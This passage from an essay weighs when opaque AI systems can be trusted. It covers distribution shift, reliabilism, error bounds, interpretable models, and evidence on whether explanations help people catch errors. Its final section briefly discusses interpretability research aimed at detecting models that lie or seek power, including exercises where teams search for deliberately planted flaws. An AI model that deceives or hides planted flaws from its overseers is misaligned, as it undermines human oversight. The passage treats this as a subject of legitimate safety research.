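| other models | "not raining", if they learned from the same pictures |
| written reasoning | "nobody is carrying an umbrella", with no mention of brightness |
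| conformal prediction | a set that contains only "not raining" |

Conformal prediction fails here because the calibration photographs have the same flaw as the training photographs. The classifier labels them all correctly with high confidence, so the threshold admits only labels with very high confidence. If 40% of the photographs in use show rain by day or a dry night, the prediction sets contain the true label only 60% of the time, despite the 90% guarantee.

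Real tests show milder versions of this failure. The probes that Farquhar and colleagues trained on one set of questions predicted errors less well on others. Moon recalibrated P(True) on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones. At a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had always abstained. Recalibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the models abstain too often, which did less damage.

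A user can't tell from the signals alone which way the error will go. To find out, the user needs some answers from the new situation that someone has marked as right or wrong. In one of Moon's experiments, a threshold of 75% set with 100 marked answers still did worse than always abstaining, while one set with 200 did better. For the rain classifier, ten photographs of rainy afternoons, labelled by someone who was there, would be enough to reveal the error.

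## Deciding whether to rely on an answer without understanding its source

A doctor who can neither check a network's diagnosis nor follow the computation behind it still has to decide whether to act on the diagnosis. Some philosophers and computer scientists think nobody should rely on such a system for important decisions unless people can understand how it works. Others think evidence of reliability is enough, as it is for many drugs.

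### Epistemic opacity

The main term in this dispute, "epistemically opaque", comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person, by nature, cannot know them all.

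Opacity is therefore relative to the person. The exclusive-or network is opaque to someone only until they have worked through its four cases. A network with a billion weights is different, because just reading the weights at one per second would take almost 32 years. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to people, since no group of humans could reproduce so many steps. The philosopher Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree that depends on how hard it is for people to know and understand why the outcomes arise.

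Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two reasons a person may not know the steps of a computation. The person may have no access to them, or may have access but be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in the time available. Users of a company's private model usually can neither access the steps nor survey them. Publishing the weights gives users access, but they still can't survey the computation.

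We rely on many processes that we can't inspect. Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people can't observe many of their own brain processes, although they can track the inputs and outputs. Long computer-checked proofs are another example. A belief therefore isn't unjustified just because we can't see how it was produced, but something else has to justify it.

### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Formanek call their answer computational reliabilism. They adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too, whether or not the customer knows how the machine works.

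The customer does need a reason to think the machine is reliable. For simulations, Durán and Formanek look to four sources:

- verification that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation of its results against measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself

Verification is harder to apply to a neural network, because nobody wrote down equations for recognising a disease, for example. The decision to rely on a network's answer therefore depends more on validation and on the network's history of use.

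Each source depends on other processes that must be reliable too. Validation against measurements, for example, is only as good as the instruments. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends. The problem affects human knowledge in general, so it is not a special objection to networks. But it matters in practice when a network learns from doctors' diagnoses and is tested against them, because the test can't reveal mistakes the doctors share.

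### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose a network has diagnosed 300 patients and later tests have confirmed every diagnosis. Its error rate may still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct diagnoses in a row would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and it would be smaller for any higher rate. To find the exact bound at 95% confidence, we solve

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which gives p = 0.0099, or just under 1%. For n cases without an error, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

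| Cases | Errors | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

An error rate of at most 1% may be good enough for suggesting further tests, but a hospital that used the network to diagnose 10,000 patients a year could still get up to about 100 wrong diagnoses each year.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 answers came from asking ten questions about each of 30 patients, and the network tended to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the evidence would be closer to what 30 independent cases provide. The bound also fails if someone picks the system because of its perfect score. Out of 20 systems that each have an error rate of 1%, we can expect about one to answer all 300 cases correctly.

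As with calibration, a good overall figure can hide poor performance on some kinds of cases. If only 15 of the 300 patients had a rare disease, the record for that disease is 15 correct out of 15, which rules out only error rates above 18%. For a disease that none of the patients had, the record puts no limit on the error rate.

### Which cases are comparable

The bound applies to the next patient only if that patient is like the previous 300. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this makes the reliability view circular when a doctor most needs help. She consults the model because the case is unusual, but which earlier cases resemble it depends on the causes of the patient's disease, which she is trying to find out.

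The doctor can partly avoid this circle. She already knows the patient's age, symptoms and test results, so she can check how the model performed on earlier patients who shared them. But patients with the same symptoms can have different diseases, and the model may be much better at recognising some than others. If the case is really unusual, she will also have few earlier patients to compare it with.

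A model can pass many tests and still fail on data from a different source. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes an example from cosmology, in which Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues used about a million simulated galaxies. A trained model could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. But models trained on galaxies from one set of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Testing an IllustrisTNG-trained model on more IllustrisTNG galaxies would have tightened the statistical bound without revealing the problem.

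The system itself can change too. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers what happens when developers update a medical model after doctors have started using it. Strictly, the 300 cases are evidence only about the version that diagnosed them. The hospital needs new tests, or a good reason to think the update didn't affect the model's reliability.

When a doctor disagrees with a system, computational reliabilism seems to recommend following whichever of the two is more reliable, but the same paper concludes that this is currently not enough to settle the disagreement. One difficulty is that overall reliability doesn't show which kinds of cases each gets right. For example, out of 100 patients, both might be right for 80, only the system for 10, only the doctor for 5, and neither for 5. The system is then right for 90 patients and the doctor for 85, and when only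 one of them is right, it is the system in 10 cases out of 15. But if the five patients only the doctor gets right all have the same rare disease, she should overrule the system whenever she suspects that disease.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that trusting a model in a new case requires something that persists from one case to the next, so we have to look at the process inside the model. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. The same answer can come from many mechanisms, some sound and some superficial. A model's success at one task is therefore weaker evidence that it will succeed at a related task than a person's success would be. They propose that a model understands something to the extent that it reliably and correctly uses sound circuitry, and that this circuitry controls the output.

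This would be an excellent reason to trust an answer, but current methods can rarely establish it. Even attribution graphs give satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts. Testing the network from outside can also reveal something that persists, as photographs of rainy afternoons would with Platzer's rain classifier. But someone has to think of those tests, and looking inside the network might suggest them.

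### Accuracy without justification

High accuracy in tests is not enough for reliabilists either. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from more than 1,850 identity photographs. Durán takes its AUROC of 0.954 to mean that it was right about 95% of the time, but AUROC doesn't measure that.

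Wu and Zhang retrained the network with the two labels assigned at random, and its accuracy fell to 48%. The original result therefore came from a real difference between the two groups of photographs, but that difference isn't necessarily a sign of criminality. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out effects of lighting, angle and clothing. Durán objects that facial traits alone can't justify the belief that someone is a criminal, however well the network sorts the photographs.

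His indicators of reliability therefore go beyond technical performance to include sound scientific practice (such as using established theories and expert assessment) and acceptance by the relevant communities after scrutiny. The face classifier does well on technical performance but has no credible theory behind it.

This is in tension with Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the theory as frequentist. On that reading, a classifier with a good enough record would be hard to reject. But Durán prefers to define reliability as a propensity, meaning how the algorithm would perform over an appropriate range of cases. The record is then only evidence of reliability, and background knowledge can outweigh it. This version seems better, but it makes the theory less independent of understanding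 than its name suggests, because people need to understand the subject well enough to judge which cases are appropriate, even if they don't understand the network.

Durán claims that looking inside the face classifier wouldn't help, because it would be circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it. This claim is too strong, because if the network relied on the curve of the mouth, learning this would give us a good reason to distrust it. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a defender of explanations could make this reply.

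### Opaque methods with independent checks

Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can trust opaque methods even when studying black holes, which nobody can visit to check the results. For any such method, they require varied training data and a continuing search for bias. In areas that astronomers have already explored, the method must also perform well against established results. In new areas, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

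One example is a search for asteroid trails in images from the Hubble telescope. More than 11,000 volunteers identified 1,488 trails, which researchers used to train a classifier. When they ran it on the whole archive, it found 2,487 new candidates, of which scientists confirmed 1,701, or 68%. A network that is wrong about almost a third of its candidates would be unreliable on its own, but this one was useful because experts checked what it found.

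They also give an example where understanding the algorithm isn't enough. PRIMO, a method for sharpening images of black holes, isn't a deep network, and its procedure is comparatively easy to understand. It learned from 30,720 simulated images of hot plasma around a black hole, and uses them to fill in details missing from the telescope data. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, no single simulation of this kind matches all the observations, and astronomers don't know why. A PRIMO image of that black hole could reproduce the simulations' errors even if every step of the algorithm were clear.

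These conditions work well for astronomers, who can wait for a second method to confirm a result, but they help less when doctors must begin treatment before anyone can confirm the diagnosis.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people often accept opaque models for no good reason. Rudin rejects many researchers' assumption that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data organised into meaningful categories such as a person's age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, performance varied by at most 1% between algorithms. Interpreting the results helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

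Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is equally accurate.

The simpler model also gives people fewer chances to make mistakes. If people have a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 items, about 73% of forms will contain an error. The COMPAS score also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. A judge who knows this can consider the crime separately, but a judge who sees only the score might assume it already includes the crime's seriousness. This is a strong argument against relying on accuracy alone, because knowing how accurate a score is doesn't tell a judge how to combine it with other information.

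Rudin also rejects the usual compromise, which is to keep the opaque model and add a second model to explain it. An explanation that matched the original perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation will sometimes be wrong. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data and could produce similar scores. A transcoder has the same problem when it matches a network's outputs by different steps.

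A bad explanation doesn't make a model's predictions less accurate, and we can measure that accuracy separately. So she goes too far when she argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, we can't trust them and therefore can't trust the original model.

Her argument is also much stronger for court records than for language. She thinks some interpretability can be built into image classifiers without losing accuracy, but nobody has found a model as simple as three rules that can write a legal summary or answer an arbitrary medical question. Weight-sparse transformers are a step towards readable language models, but they need far more computation than ordinary transformers.

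### The case from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. In both cases, experience with patients was better evidence that the drug worked than any theory of the mechanism.

Plausible theories about treatments have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. Researchers hoped that large doses of beta-carotene and retinol would protect people from lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because the people taking them had more lung cancer and a higher death rate. Defenders of opaque systems in medicine conclude that careful testing matters more than an explanation where knowledge of causes is poor, and that choosing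 a less accurate system because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths.

The comparison with drugs has limits. A company can replace a model overnight, whereas a drug's composition stays the same from year to year. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions, but people can ask a language model about anything, so a trial of one use gives little evidence about the others.

Both sides cite a network that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care might have denied it to patients who would die without it. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that doctors could read and correct.

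Defenders of opaque systems reply that the network was right about who dies under current treatment, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. A proper trial of that use would have exposed the problem, but patients in the trial might have died, whereas a doctor could find the same problem by reading the simpler model.

Another reply is that patients depend on the decisions a doctor makes with the system, not on the system alone. Suppose an opaque system is right 92% of the time and a readable one 90%. If doctors catch a tenth of the opaque system's errors and half of the readable one's, 7.2% of final decisions are wrong with the opaque system and 5% with the readable one. The argument depends on whether explanations help people catch errors.

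### Whether explanations help people catch errors

People judge an answer correctly when they accept a right one or reject a wrong one. An explanation that makes people more trusting can increase their correct judgements overall while leading them to accept more wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, explanations raise acceptance of right answers from 80% to 90% and of wrong answers from 50% to 70%.

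| System's accuracy | Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | no | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| 80% | yes | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78 |
| 50% | no | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 65 |
| 50% | yes | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 60 |

People do better overall with the more accurate system because most of its answers should be accepted. An experiment that reported only the last column would not show the increase in accepted errors.

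In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from a system that was about as accurate as people were. The system's recommendations improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement.

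Later experiments with language models had similar results. In a controlled experiment with 308 participants, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People overestimated accuracy less when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence.

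A model wrote the explanations in these language-model experiments, so the results don't rule out that a faithful account of its computation would help. They do show that we can't expect people to tell good explanations from bad ones by how the text reads. One reason, according to *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), is that fluency is a sign of understanding in human experts, but a language model can write a fluent explanation without comparable competence. Sources and inconsistencies probably help because they give the reader something to check. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) similarly requires that users be able to evaluate what a system offers them.

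### What interpretability should aim for

Researchers who study the inside of networks also disagree about whether to aim for understanding or for tools that demonstrably work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues for understanding, the more ambitious aim. He wants something like a brain scan for AI models that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with a model's strengths and weaknesses. He would "bet strongly" on reaching this within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic aims to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

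Such a scan would assess a model in general, not certify each of its answers. As early evidence, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can help, but not that they were necessary. Amodei also reports that researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

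A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. They blame the flawed assumption that researchers can reduce such complex systems to mechanisms simple enough for people to follow. Turner and colleagues' one-layer model supports this doubt, since tens of millions of its virtual weights seemed worth keeping. But the claim that there has been no insight is too sweeping, because Gao and colleagues used their circuit for counting brackets to correctly predict errors that nobody had yet looked for.

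Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a change at Google DeepMind. Their newsletter says DeepMind was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability, while the version on the AI Frontiers website says only that its researchers were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. The narrower wording fits better with what the team did next. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe, and would measure progress by results on test tasks that stand in for those problems. It recommends "method minimalism", or trying simple methods such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning before building anything more complicated. Simple methods can do better, as when a Llama model's stated confidence beat a probe on arithmetic.

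Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presents this as a way to have more effect on the safety of present models. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that interpretability can't support very confident conclusions but is still worth having alongside other safeguards.

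Defenders of more basic research object that its uses are hard to foresee. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases where understanding led to better systems. It starts with Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new way of tracing an image classifier's decisions to find a more accurate design. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues against judging interpretability by whether it improves a chosen measure.

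The pragmatic approach applies reliabilism to the tools themselves. A researcher trusts a tool because it has worked on problems with known answers, rather than because its account of the network is convincing. This discipline is useful because many convincing circuits have turned out to be unfaithful. But like a doctor's 300 cases, a tool's record is only evidence about similar cases. If a tool finds all of 30 flaws that researchers planted in models, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of flaws like those, but a flaw that arises by itself in training may be quite different.
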